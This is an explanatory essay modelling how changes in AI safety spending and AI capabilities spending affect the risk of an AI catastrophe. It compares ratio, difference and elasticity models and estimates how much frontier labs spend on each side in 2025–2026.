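# How changes in AI safety funding and AI capabilities funding affect AI risk: relative and absolute comparisons

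## The question and the quantities involved

AI companies and their investors spend money to make AI systems more capable by buying chips, training larger models and paying researchers to find better methods. This is usually called capabilities funding. Other people, and some of the same companies, spend far less on lowering the chance that these systems cause a catastrophe, which is usually called safety funding. The question here is how a change in one compares with a change in the other. Suppose a donor gives 1 million dollars to safety research in the same week that an AI company raises an extra 1 million dollars and spends it on training stronger models. Does the risk of an AI catastrophe go up, go down or stay the same?

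Suppose the world spends 100 million dollars a year on AI safety and 100 billion on capabilities (the numbers are invented). A donor then gives 1 million dollars to safety, and a company raises 1 million for capabilities. Whether risk rises or falls overall depends on how spending affects risk. If equal dollar amounts offset each other, risk stays the same. If equal percentage increases offset each other, risk falls, because safety spending has grown by 1 percent and capabilities spending by only 0.001 percent. The company would have to raise 1 billion dollars to offset the donation in percentage terms, which would far outweigh it in dollar terms. If a dollar of capabilities work does more harm than a dollar of safety work does good, the original two payments increase risk.

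The question grew out of Bostrom's (2002) proposal, in *Existential Risks*, for "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He argued that people probably cannot stop a technology with large commercial potential, but can influence how fast different technologies arrive and in what order. He considered progress that helps attack and defence equally to be broadly neutral for security, but gave no unit for comparing the two. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, applied the idea to AI by asking safety researchers to show that their work improves the balance between safety and general capabilities, not just a safety score.

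### What the words cover

Safety funding, written S, is the money or compute (processing time on specialised chips) devoted each year to reducing the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. In this section, S covers all spenders, including philanthropists, governments and AI companies' own safety teams. Capabilities funding, written C, is the money or compute devoted each year to making AI systems more capable. Here it includes research and training but excludes the resources used to run finished models for customers. Including those resources can greatly change the ratio of S to C. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a hypothetical lab that uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. S is then a tenth of C, or a nineteenth if C includes serving customers.

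The catastrophe in question is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could end in the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. Others find such outcomes implausible, because they expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Gan uses a strict version, "absorbing" loss of control, which is irreversible. It excludes fraud, job losses and other harms from which societies can recover.

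An absolute change is a change in dollars, or in units of compute or staff. A relative change is that change as a percentage of the existing amount. A well-known formula for comparing causes includes the conversion between the two. A reference page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, credits the formula to Owen Cotton-Barratt, who developed it in 2014. It multiplies the good done per percent of a problem solved, the percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources, and the percent increase in resources per extra dollar. The product is the good done per extra dollar. The last factor is arithmetic, since an extra $1 million is 1 percent of a $100 million field and 0.1 percent of a $1 billion one. The second factor, progress per percent increase in resources, is an empirical claim. Using the same value for small and large fields assumes that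 progress depends on the percentage increase in resources rather than the dollar amount.

The marginal effect of spending is what the next dollar does, and the average effect is the total effect divided by total spending. The two can differ greatly. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a funder with 4 billion dollars for reducing AI risk, who spends it on the best schedule the model can find. On the paper's inputs, the funder achieves roughly a 32 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AI about as able as people across most tasks) goes well. With a thousandth of the money, the chance is about 3 percent, so the average gain is about 7 percentage points per billion dollars. Adding a tenth more money, 400 million dollars, raises the chance only from 31.7 to 33.2 percent, a little under 4 points per billion, or about half the average.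 Cook and Corlouer stress that the inputs are guesses, so the numbers deserve little weight. The distinction still matters because a million-dollar gift is a marginal change, while a record of what safety research has achieved in total is evidence about the average.

### From money to hazard

Every answer to the opening case has to specify how much work the money buys, how much progress that work yields, how progress in safety and capabilities determines the hazard (the danger per month or year), and what probability of catastrophe follows from that hazard.

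*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones 2025) models extinction probability as a direct function of safety spending, without separate steps for work and progress. In its baseline, the risk starts at 1 percent, and no amount of money can remove half of it. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of the rest, which lowers the risk to 0.75 percent. This model is enough for the paper's purpose, which is to find how much society should pay for safety. It cannot settle the opening case because it leaves out capabilities spending. It also still relies on assumptions about work and progress, which are combined in the shape of one curve.

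How much work a given sum buys depends on the price of that work. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers in a race, each of whom buys compute at a given price and divides it between safety and performance. The price is the same for both uses and does not change with the amount bought. This seems reasonable for rented chips but much less so for experienced safety researchers, since doubling the salary budget does not double the number of such people within the year. Cook and Corlouer let the price vary, so that research can become cheaper or more expensive as it accumulates, and influence over AI developers can become more expensive as other actors compete for it. A further assumption is that the donor's million adds to what others would have spent rather than replacing it.

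Work then turns into progress at some rate of return. Jensen and colleagues use a power law on each side:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B are constants. The exponent β is the percentage gain in performance from 1 percent more compute, and α is the corresponding gain in safety at a fixed level of performance. If both are 0.5, doubling the compute multiplies the output by about 1.4. A positive θ means that systems become harder to make safe as they become more capable. Jensen and colleagues can cite many scaling experiments with neural networks for the performance equation. They acknowledge that far less research exists for the safety equation, and rely on results from some safety benchmarks. They therefore make a large implicit assumption that safety research responds to resources in the same general way as capability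 research, and that both curves hold well beyond the range in which anyone has measured them. Gan uses a different curve for safety. In his baseline, half of the safety learning happens with no dedicated compute, for instance when a lab studies the models it has already deployed. Doubling safety compute from 5 to 10 percent of the total then speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth.

Nobody has measured how the two kinds of progress combine into a hazard, and the published models differ widely on it:

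- Gan multiplies. Capability creates a danger, and safety knowledge scales the whole of it down, so that a fixed addition to knowledge halves every later hazard whether that hazard is large or small. Part of the danger is state risk, which builds up with the time spent at a given level of capability. The rest is step risk, which comes with each gain in capability however fast developers make it.
- *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) uses a distance. Danger appears only when capability rises above a safety threshold, and beyond that point the hazard depends on the size of the gap. The threshold advances at a fixed rate that no firm can change, so the donor's million would have nothing to act on.
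- Jensen and colleagues leave out the hazard rate and treat each developer's safety level as the odds against a disaster. A level of 3 means a 75 percent chance that the developer causes none. In their base case these chances multiply, so two such developers together give a 56 percent chance of a safe outcome.

Relative and absolute comparisons make different assumptions about how safety work reduces risk. Safety work may reduce whatever danger exists by some proportion, or it may keep safety ahead of capabilities, so that danger arises when capabilities overtake it. A funder who has not chosen between these assumptions does not yet have a model of how funding affects risk.

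### From hazard to probability

The word "hazard" needs care, because Hendrycks and Mazeika use it in the engineers' sense, for any source of danger. In the models discussed here it is a rate: the probability per month (or year) that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Write it as λ. Adding it up over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and from H comes the probability of catastrophe, P:

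H = ∫ λ(t) dt

P = 1 − e^(−H)

This follows from cutting the period into very short slices of length dt. The chance of getting through one slice is 1 − λdt, which is almost exactly e^(−λdt). Multiplying these chances together adds their exponents, so the chance of getting through the whole period is e^(−H). The formula assumes that nobody recovers from the catastrophe and that the period has a definite end. Gan ends the period when AI reaches the top of his capability scale, because he assumes the danger is then over.

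H is not itself a probability, and it can exceed 1. While it is small the two are nearly equal. Among the conversions in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a hazard of 0.0492 a month, held for one month, means a 4.8 percent chance of catastrophe, whereas 1.20 a month means about 70 percent. The gap between H and P has a consequence for anyone who wants to compare safety efforts. Suppose some effort cuts the cumulative hazard in half:

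| P before | H before | H after | P after | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.29 | 0.14 | about 13% | about 12 |
| 75% | 1.39 | 0.69 | 50% | 25 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 2.30 | 90% | 9 |

The same relative cut in hazard can produce quite different absolute cuts in the probability of catastrophe, P. Readers can check the table quickly because halving H replaces the probability of survival with its square root, so 0.25 becomes 0.5 and 0.01 becomes 0.1. The fall in percentage points is largest when P starts at 75 percent. At lower starting values there is less probability to remove, and at higher ones the remaining hazard is still large enough to make catastrophe likely.

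Which row applies is a matter of judgment. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a starting probability of 75 percent from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose figure is for a scenario in which AI development runs at full speed. It also uses 25 percent, Samotsvety Forecasting's probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and reports medians of 5 to 10 percent from surveys of AI researchers. At 5 to 10 percent, halving H nearly halves P. The starting probability also changes how large a policy's effect looks in percentage points. In the AI Futures Project's example, requiring developers to make the case that a system is safe before they continue lowers the probability from 75 to 40 percent, a fall of 35 points. Gan applies the same proportional cut in hazard to a starting probability of 25 percent and gets 10 percent, a fall of 15 points.

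For this reason, it is simpler to measure the effect of funding on H first and convert to P only at the end. Two elasticities describe this effect. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent change in another. Here, e_S is the percentage by which H falls when S rises by 1 percent, and e_C is the percentage by which H rises when C rises by 1 percent.

The conversion at the end is reliable only if a person has a single value of H in mind. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI is almost harmless (H = 0.01) and that it is almost certainly fatal (H = 10). The average probability of catastrophe is then 50.5 percent. Halving H in both cases lowers the average only to 49.9 percent, because the harmless case had little risk to begin with and the fatal one is still almost certainly fatal at H = 5. If a single known H gave the same 50.5 percent, halving it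 would lower the probability to about 30 percent.

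## When equal percentages cancel and when equal dollars do

One rule of thumb is that a percentage increase in safety spending cancels an equal percentage increase in capabilities spending. A commenter in an online discussion assumed this when suggesting how much a subscriber to an AI service might donate to offset the fee, but said they hadn't thought much about it and that a different ratio might be better. The rule would settle the opening case, and it is convenient because it requires only the current spending on each side, but it depends on a strong assumption about how risk works.

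As in the previous section, S counts every safety spender and C leaves out the cost of serving customers.

### Ratios and differences

Suppose the equal-percentage rule holds for every percentage and every starting point. Then multiplying S and C by the same number never changes the cumulative hazard H. Multiplying both by 1/C turns safety funding into S/C and capabilities funding into 1 without changing H, so H can depend only on S/C. Conversely, if H depends only on S/C, multiplying both by the same number cannot change it. The equal-percentage rule is therefore equivalent to the ratio model. The rule does not determine how strongly risk responds to the ratio. Halving S/C might double the hazard or raise it by 5 percent, and equal percentages would cancel in both cases.

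A similar argument applies to dollars. If adding the same sum to both sides never changes H, then subtracting S from both sides doesn't either. That leaves no safety funding and C − S of capabilities funding, so H can depend only on C − S. This is the difference model. (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the race model from the previous section, also has a hazard that depends on a gap, but between capability and a safety threshold, not between two budgets.)

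If S = 1 and C = 100, in any unit of money, adding 1 to each nearly doubles S/C, from 0.01 to 0.0198, and leaves C − S at 99. This is a large gain for safety under the ratio model and no change under the difference model. Doubling both instead leaves S/C at 0.01 but doubles C − S from 99 to 198, which means no change under the ratio model and more danger under the difference model.

A practical advantage of the ratio model is that people can use its percentage rule without knowing how productive a dollar is on either side, provided the relative productivity stays constant. Suppose a dollar of safety work does three times as much as a dollar of capabilities work. In the ratio model, H then depends on 3S/C and equal percentages still cancel, whereas in the difference model H depends on C − 3S and equal dollars no longer cancel.

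### What each form assumes

Economists who study conflict had already used a ratio form for years when Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared it with a difference form. He was interested in any contest where rivals spend resources to win a prize, such as a war, a lawsuit, an election or a campaign for a government favour. Let x and y be the efforts of the two sides, and p the first side's chance of winning. The two forms are:

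ratio form: p/(1 − p) = (x/y)^m

difference form: p/(1 − p) = e^(a(x − y))

The constants m and a determine how much effort matters to the outcome.

In the ratio form, a side that spends nothing is certain to lose if its rival spends anything, but in the difference form it keeps some chance of winning. In one of Hirshleifer's examples of the difference form, a side that spends nothing has a 6.7 percent chance against a rival that spends about 66. He expected the ratio form to suit nearly ideal conditions, such as an open battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness. He thought the difference form would suit contests where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted.

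If nobody spends anything on AI safety, S/C is zero whatever the size of C, so the ratio model implies that a tiny AI industry without safety spending is as dangerous as a huge one. This is clearly wrong, so the model can at best work when S is not close to zero. One repair is to include safety progress that nobody pays for separately. In Gan's baseline, half of the safety learning needs no dedicated compute. Suppose this free progress is worth S₀ of spending, so that H depends on (S + S₀)/C. If S₀ equals S, safety funding has to rise by 2 percent to cancel a 1 percent rise in C.

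The difference form is also hard to accept because, as Hirshleifer showed, one more unit of effort has the same effect on the outcome whichever side makes it, however unequal the two sides are. If safety had $1 and capabilities had $100, the second dollar of safety work would do as much as the 101st dollar of capabilities work, which is surprising if the smaller field still has its best projects ahead of it. The difference form also has increasing returns until the two sides are equal. Hirshleifer wanted this property because an army gains enormously when it goes from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger. Applied to AI, it means each safety dollar would do more than the last until safety spending caught up with capabilities spending. This might make sense if safety work is useless until its funding nearly matches that of capabilities, but otherwise there's little reason to expect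 it.

Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya classify the theoretical foundations of these functions into four types, and find that all four can produce the family that includes the ratio form. The ratio form therefore has theoretical support beyond convenience, but only for contests. AI companies aren't trying to cause a catastrophe and would suffer from one too, so Hirshleifer's predictions of how much each side will spend do not carry over. His formulas are still useful for seeing what each form implies about risk.

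### The general form and the break-even rate

A more flexible model gives each side its own exponent:

H = k · C^(e_C) · S^(−e_S)

The constant k sets the overall level of danger, and the exponents are the two elasticities from the previous section.

To find the break-even rate, first take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

ln H = ln k + e_C · ln C − e_S · ln S

A small change in a logarithm is a proportional change in the quantity itself. If C rises by a small amount dC and S by a small amount dS, then:

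dH/H = e_C · (dC/C) − e_S · (dS/S)

Risk stays the same when the two terms on the right are equal:

e_S · (dS/S) = e_C · (dC/C)

Solving for dS/dC gives the number of safety dollars that cancel one more dollar of capabilities funding:

dS/dC = (e_C/e_S) · (S/C)

The factor e_C/e_S compares how strongly risk responds to a given percentage change in capabilities funding and in safety funding. The factor S/C converts percentages into dollars. The constant k drops out, so two people who disagree about whether the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent or 60 percent can still agree on the break-even rate. Within this model, the commenter who proposed the equal-percentage rule was right to doubt that the probability of doom mattered much to the comparison.

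The ratio model is the case e_C = e_S, which gives a break-even rate of S/C. The difference model has a break-even rate of 1, which requires e_C/e_S = C/S. Constant exponents can therefore match the difference model's rate at only one value of C/S. The table below starts from S = 1 and C = 100.

| Model | e_C/e_S at the start | Safety dollars that cancel one more capabilities dollar | S needed after C doubles to 200 |
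|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 1 | 0.01 | 2 |
| General, e_C = 0.4 and e_S = 0.3 | 1.33 | 0.013 | 2.5 |
| General, e_C = 1 and e_S = 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 | 4 |
| Difference | 100 | 1 | 101 |

Doubling both capabilities and safety spending multiplies H by 2^(e_C − e_S). With exponents of 0.4 and 0.3, this raises the hazard by about 7 percent. Adding 1 to each multiplies H by 1.01^(e_C) × 2^(−e_S), which lowers the hazard by about 18 percent with the same exponents. So if the exponents are at all similar, equal dollar increases affect the hazard much more through safety than through capabilities. At these spending levels, small equal dollar increases would cancel only if the hazard responded 100 times as strongly to a percentage change in capabilities spending as to one in safety spending.

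### Curves of equal risk

If C is on the horizontal axis and S is on the vertical axis, the break-even rate is the slope of a curve joining points with the same risk. Owen Cotton-Barratt's "safety tax function" is such a curve. It gives the safety investment needed at each level of capability to keep a dangerous technology within some tolerated level of risk. The "tax" is this investment as a percentage of the investment in capability. Each level of tolerated risk has its own curve, like the contour lines on a map, and changes in funding cancel when they move the world along one of these curves. Cotton-Barratt's axes show total investment to date, whereas S and C are yearly amounts, so his curves apply directly to S and C only if both have been growing at the same steady rate.

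Each model implies a different set of contours:

- In the ratio model they are straight lines through the origin. The line through C = 100 and S = 1 also passes through C = 200 and S = 2, so the tax stays at 1 percent.
- In the difference model they are parallel lines at 45 degrees. The line through C = 100 and S = 1 also passes through C = 200 and S = 101. The tax jumps from 1 percent to about 50 percent, and approaches 100 percent as spending grows further.
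- In the general form, S has to grow in proportion to C^(e_C/e_S). The line bends upwards if e_C is larger than e_S, and the tax keeps rising. It flattens if e_C is smaller, and the tax keeps falling.

Some technologies have contours that fit none of these descriptions. Engineers solved noisy signals with error-correcting codes, and builders can use fire-resistant materials in much larger buildings than their first ones. After such a solution, the contour is nearly flat and extra capability needs almost no extra safety work. Computer security keeps needing more safety work because new infrastructure keeps creating new ways to attack it. Cotton-Barratt expects AI to need its highest safety tax when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. The general form cannot produce such a peak with constant exponents, because its tax always rises, always falls or stays constant. A peak requires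 e_C/e_S to start above 1 and later fall below it.

The spacing of the contours shows how much safety work it takes to reduce risk. Halving the hazard takes 41 percent more safety funding if e_S is 2, and four times the original funding if e_S is 0.5. Wide spacing can also reflect uncertainty about how hard the problem is, since a funder who wants to be confident that risk is low has to fund enough work for the case where the problem is very hard.

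### Growth models with two kinds of research

Economists have put similar exponents into models of long-run growth. Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, a draft of an article that came out in 2016, divides scientists between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. Workers then use those ideas to produce consumption goods and life-saving goods. In the notation used here, a person's death rate is:

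death rate = (life-saving goods per person)^(−e_S)

Consumption doesn't appear in this formula, so e_C and the break-even rate are both zero. Extra research on consumption reduces the number of lives saved only because those scientists could have worked on saving lives instead.

The second exponent that matters in this model describes preferences. Jones writes γ for how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If γ − 1 is larger than e_S, the value of a life rises faster than the death rate falls, and the best policy moves ever more scientists and workers into saving lives. If it is smaller, the best policy moves them towards consumption. Neither result compares harmful research with protective research, because none of the research in this model is harmful. (Jones also has a simpler "Russian roulette" model, in which each new idea has a small chance of killing people,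 but it has no safety research.)

Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a draft of a working paper from 2020, added the missing exponent. He was interested in threats to civilisation as a whole, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, and described his model as a formal version of Bostrom's differential technological development. In the present notation, its hazard rate is:

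hazard rate = k · (total consumption)^(e_C) · (total safety goods)^(−e_S)

These elasticities apply to the goods that society produces, not to research budgets, so they can't be used directly in the break-even formula for AI funding. They do show what happens when two opposing activities grow together. If society always devotes the same share of its workers and scientists to safety, the hazard rate grows at (e_C − e_S) times the growth rate of total output. If e_C is 0.4, e_S is 0.3 and output grows by 3 percent a year, the hazard rate grows by 0.3 percent a year and doubles in about 230 years. If e_C is less than e_S, the hazard rate falls towards zero even if the safety share never rises. If the two are equal, it settles at a constant level.

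If e_C is larger than e_S, a constant safety share eventually leads to disaster, but a growing share may prevent it. Whether it does depends partly on how productive research is. If e_C/e_S is larger than 1 + r, where r is the percentage by which output per person eventually grows for each 1 percent of population growth, the hazard keeps growing even when almost everyone works on safety. Aschenbrenner uses published estimates that put r between 0.5 and 2, so this limit lies between 1.5 and 3. Below it, society can bring the hazard down to zero, provided that the value of extra consumption falls fast enough (γ above 1) for people to keep moving resources into safety.

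Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, contrasts the two papers. In Jones's main model, growth is less valuable than safety but not harmful. In Aschenbrenner's, a larger economy is more dangerous if all else is equal, but faster growth can still improve the chance of long-run survival, because a richer society spends more on safety and so is in danger for fewer years.

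Aschenbrenner's limit does not apply directly to AI. His model has no end date, so a hazard that never falls eventually makes catastrophe certain, however small the hazard is. If the dangerous period for AI lasts 10 years, a slowly rising hazard may add up to very little risk. But e_C − e_S still determines whether equal growth on both sides makes the world safer or more dangerous.

### Why would scale make no difference?

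Aschenbrenner calls e_C − e_S the "scale effect" and describes zero as a "knife-edge" case. He points out that earlier papers on catastrophes implicitly assumed a value of zero by supposing that society could avert a given set of disasters with a constant share of its output. The equal-percentage rule rests on the same assumption about AI. Zero requires two unrelated effects to be exactly the same size, so it is not a neutral default.

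The race model of Jensen and colleagues, for example, has exponents α for safety compute, β for performance compute and θ for the safety lost as performance rises. Equal percentage increases in the two kinds of compute leave safety unchanged only if α = βθ. If α and β are both 0.5, θ has to be exactly 1. Nothing in the model pushes θ towards that value.

There is some reason to expect a rough balance. If safety researchers have to run experiments on the most capable models, their experiments get more expensive as the models do, so a constant share of compute may support a roughly constant number of experiments. Gan similarly assumes that safety learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not the amount, but in his model capability research does depend on the amount. If a lab doubles its total compute and keeps the same shares, capability research goes about 1.4 times as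 fast at any given level of capability, while safety research still produces the same learning per month. The lab then reaches each level with less safety knowledge but also spends less time there, so there is no reason to expect the cumulative hazard to stay the same, even though S/C hasn't changed.

Once someone has found a good safety method, any number of developers can use it with little extra research, which should make a larger field safer. But a larger industry also runs more systems in more places, and a single irreversible failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Aschenbrenner similarly argues for using total quantities instead of amounts per person, because a nuclear winter depends on the total number of warheads and climate change on total emissions.

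He also thinks history suggests that e_C is larger than e_S. Technological risk and the share of output that goes to safety both appear to have risen over the past century. Under his formula, if e_C were no larger than e_S, a constant or rising safety share would have kept the hazard constant or lowered it. This inference rests on little evidence, and Aschenbrenner admits he could not find good data on safety spending. Much of the rise in risk may also come from a few discoveries, such as nuclear weapons, which are weak evidence of how an extra dollar of ordinary research affects risk.

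A moderate scale effect may not matter much to a funder, though. With exponents of 0.4 and 0.3, the equal-percentage rule underestimates the break-even rate by a quarter, which is small compared with the hundredfold gap between the ratio and difference models.

### Measuring the elasticities

Researchers can estimate e_S for ordinary health care because people die every year and governments count the deaths. Jones notes that between 1960 and 2007, age-adjusted death rates in the United States fell 1.2 percent a year while inflation-adjusted health spending rose 4.1 percent a year. Dividing the first number by the second gives an elasticity of 0.29, which is probably too high because it credits health spending with the whole improvement. He also cites a more careful estimate of 0.10 to 0.25 for people aged 20 to 80.

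No such series exists for AI catastrophe, and judgments of the danger are far too uncertain to replace one. Clancy uses a forecasting tournament to study biotechnology, and he estimates that the experts' forecasts of annual extinction risk in it were 140 times those of the superforecasters, who have strong records on other questions. An extra grant might change the risk by a few percent, and nobody can detect a change that small when forecasts differ this much.

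Even a perfect record of the hazard might not be enough. In the general form:

growth of H = e_C × growth of C − e_S × growth of S

Suppose the hazard grows by 2 percent a year while S and C both grow by 20 percent. Then e_C − e_S is 0.1. This is consistent with e_C = 0.2 and e_S = 0.1, but also with e_C = 1.1 and e_S = 1.0. With the first pair, safety funding has to grow twice as fast as capabilities funding to hold risk constant. With the second, it has to grow only 10 percent faster. Researchers would need periods when the two kinds of spending grew at different rates, for reasons unrelated to the danger, to tell which pair is right.

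The exponents of 0.4 and 0.3 come from Aschenbrenner's simulation, which he presents as reasonable values for illustration, not as estimates. Experiments on current AI systems could measure how much a particular kind of safety training reduces a particular kind of failure. The results would be useful evidence about one part of e_S, but using them to estimate the elasticity of catastrophe with respect to all safety funding would still take a lot of judgment.

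### Large changes

The assumption of constant elasticities is most reliable for small percentage changes. Capabilities spending is so large that most individual payments change it by a tiny percentage, but one large donor may be able to double the funding for part of the safety field. In the example with S = 1, adding one unit is a 100 percent increase.

*Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of Aschenbrenner's paper, describes his hazard formula as "a vast simplification" of how the world might affect existential risk, but allows that it may still be roughly right and recommends only a small shift towards his conclusions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) offers two alternatives for the effect of consumption, in which the hazard rises either in proportion to the logarithm of consumption or towards a fixed maximum. In both, the elasticity falls as the economy grows. For example,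 if hazard is proportional to 1 + ln C, where C is consumption, its elasticity is 1 when C is 1 but only about 0.18 when C is 100. An estimate from an early period would then greatly exaggerate the effect of later spending.

The choice of formula matters even more on the safety side. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, replaced the hazard function in the earlier paper of the same name. In the new version, a society consumes some fraction of what it could produce and gives up the rest for safety, through spending or through restrictions on dangerous activities. The hazard depends on the level of technology and on the fraction consumed. Write C for consumption and S for what society gives up, so that potential output is C + S. With the exponents they use in their simulation, the hazard rate is:

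hazard rate = k · C²/(C + S)

At C = 100 and S = 1, it now takes about 1.02 dollars of safety to cancel one more dollar of consumption. Adding 1 to both C and S leaves the hazard almost unchanged, while doubling both doubles it. The earlier formula, with exponents of 0.4 and 0.3, gives a break-even rate of about 1.3 cents of safety per dollar of consumption, which is lower by a factor of more than 70.

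The reason is how each formula treats the first few dollars of safety funding. In the earlier one, going from 1 to 2 doubles the safety input, which has a large effect. In the later one, it only lowers the fraction consumed from about 99 to 98 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the shape of their function near full consumption could be changed without affecting their long-run results, which depend on what happens when society consumes only a small fraction of its potential. A world that spends 1 on safety for every 100 on capabilities consumes nearly all of its potential, so their long-run results cannot show whether it takes a cent or a dollar of safety funding to cancel the next capabilities dollar.

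## How much is spent on each side, and what to count

The examples so far have mostly used 1 dollar of safety funding for every 100 dollars of capabilities funding. The real figure for 2026 could be above 6 dollars or as low as 3 cents per 100 dollars, depending on which spending is counted. Investors want data on capabilities spending, so those data are fairly good, but data on safety spending are poor. The largest part of safety spending may be computing time inside AI companies, which outsiders cannot check.

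### Three ways to count capabilities funding

The broadest definition of C is all investment in AI chips and data centres. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts it at close to 1 trillion dollars a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of everything the world produces. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks spending and computing power in the industry.)

Much of this money has little to do with the most capable models. Companies use the same chips to choose which adverts and videos people see, to generate images and to run freely available models. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Chips also last for years, so a year's investment is more than the cost of the compute used that year.

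A second definition is everything that frontier companies spend. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. These figures come from the journalist Ed Zitron, not a public filing, though the Financial Times verified them. The costs include salaries and serving customers as well as research.

The largest number in a company's accounts can be a misleading measure of its spending. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 and reported a net loss of 80.7 billion dollars for the first half of the year. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), 72.4 billion of this was a change in the estimated value of financial instruments, which paid for no research. The company's compute and infrastructure cost 8.9 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz,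 2026) puts its compute commitments at roughly 800 billion, but some of those payments fall as late as 2045. Counting them all as one year's spending would make Anthropic's C more than 40 times too large.

The third definition counts only the compute that companies use for research and training. OpenAI reportedly spent 16 billion dollars on cloud compute in 2025, and about half went to research and training, so C on this definition is around 8 billion. (Epoch AI had earlier cited a projection of about 9 billion.) C for OpenAI in 2025 is therefore 34 billion or 8 billion, depending on the definition.

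Press reports about "the cost of training" a model often use an even narrower number, the cost of the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that the final runs for OpenAI's released models cost about $500 million in 2024, a tenth of what the company spent on compute for research and training. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and basic research. That work is at least as important to future capabilities as the final run, so a measure of capabilities spending should include it.

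The best definition of capabilities spending depends on where the danger comes from. Research compute is a suitable measure if the danger comes mainly from the arrival of more capable systems. If the danger depends more on how many systems are running, data-centre investment is closer to the right measure, even though most of it pays for things that people wouldn't normally call capabilities research.

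### How companies divide their compute

The published estimates of research shares are less precise than they look. For OpenAI in 2024, Epoch AI started from press reports of 3 billion dollars for training, 1.8 billion for running models and 1 billion for research compute, a cost the company was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so doubled the research figure to 2 billion. That puts research and training at 5 billion, about three quarters of the total. The assumption makes little difference, since the share would be 77 percent if the cost were spread over three years and 69 percent if it were not spread at all. The bigger weakness is that the figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last months of the year are projected. The figures also appear to leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

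By 2025, OpenAI's compute spending was split roughly evenly between research and serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion to $8 or 9 billion, but its share of the total fell because spending on serving customers grew faster. The share alone would therefore wrongly suggest that C fell.

Gan cites an estimate that research took about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. He also takes bounds from the company's registration statement, the document it filed before selling shares. Serving paying customers took at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026, so at least 62 percent and 73 percent, respectively, went to other uses. Those other uses include serving free users and the company's own use of its models, so the research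 share could be well below 73 percent. They also include some safety work, which belongs in S.

### Safety work inside the companies

Gan reports one direct measurement, Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. Staff produced this figure by labelling the work as best they could. Anthropic plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so it does not routinely keep the records that would give a more accurate estimate.

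Even with those problems, the estimate implies a surprisingly large sum. Anthropic spent 5.56 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, or about 22 billion a year at that rate. If between half and 73 percent of this goes to research, safety's 6 percent share of the research spending is roughly 0.7 to 1 billion dollars a year. That would be several times what all foundations were giving to AI safety a few years earlier. This estimate depends on one week being typical and on Anthropic defining safety as this report does, and neither is certain.

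Counting staff gives a very different total. A rough 2023 calculation put safety spending at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture at about 32 million dollars a year combined. It multiplied the likely size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover other costs. The companies have grown enormously since then, but the method also affects the total, because doubling salaries cannot capture the cost of experiments that use thousands of chips.

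Some people have proposed much higher shares than 6 percent. In a 2024 article cited by Gan, Yoshua Bengio and others called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, a wider category than S. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. This was an absolute commitment, although stated as a percentage, because later purchases did not count. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100 chips (a standard Nvidia model) at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. If "secured" meant roughly the compute in use at the end of 2023, the promised 20 percent equaled only 1.2 percent of what OpenAI had two years later.

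Outside audits may not improve these data soon. In a White House accord of September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed to independent audits of their internal controls, but Gan points out that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls work without finding out how much the company spends on them.

### Foundations and governments

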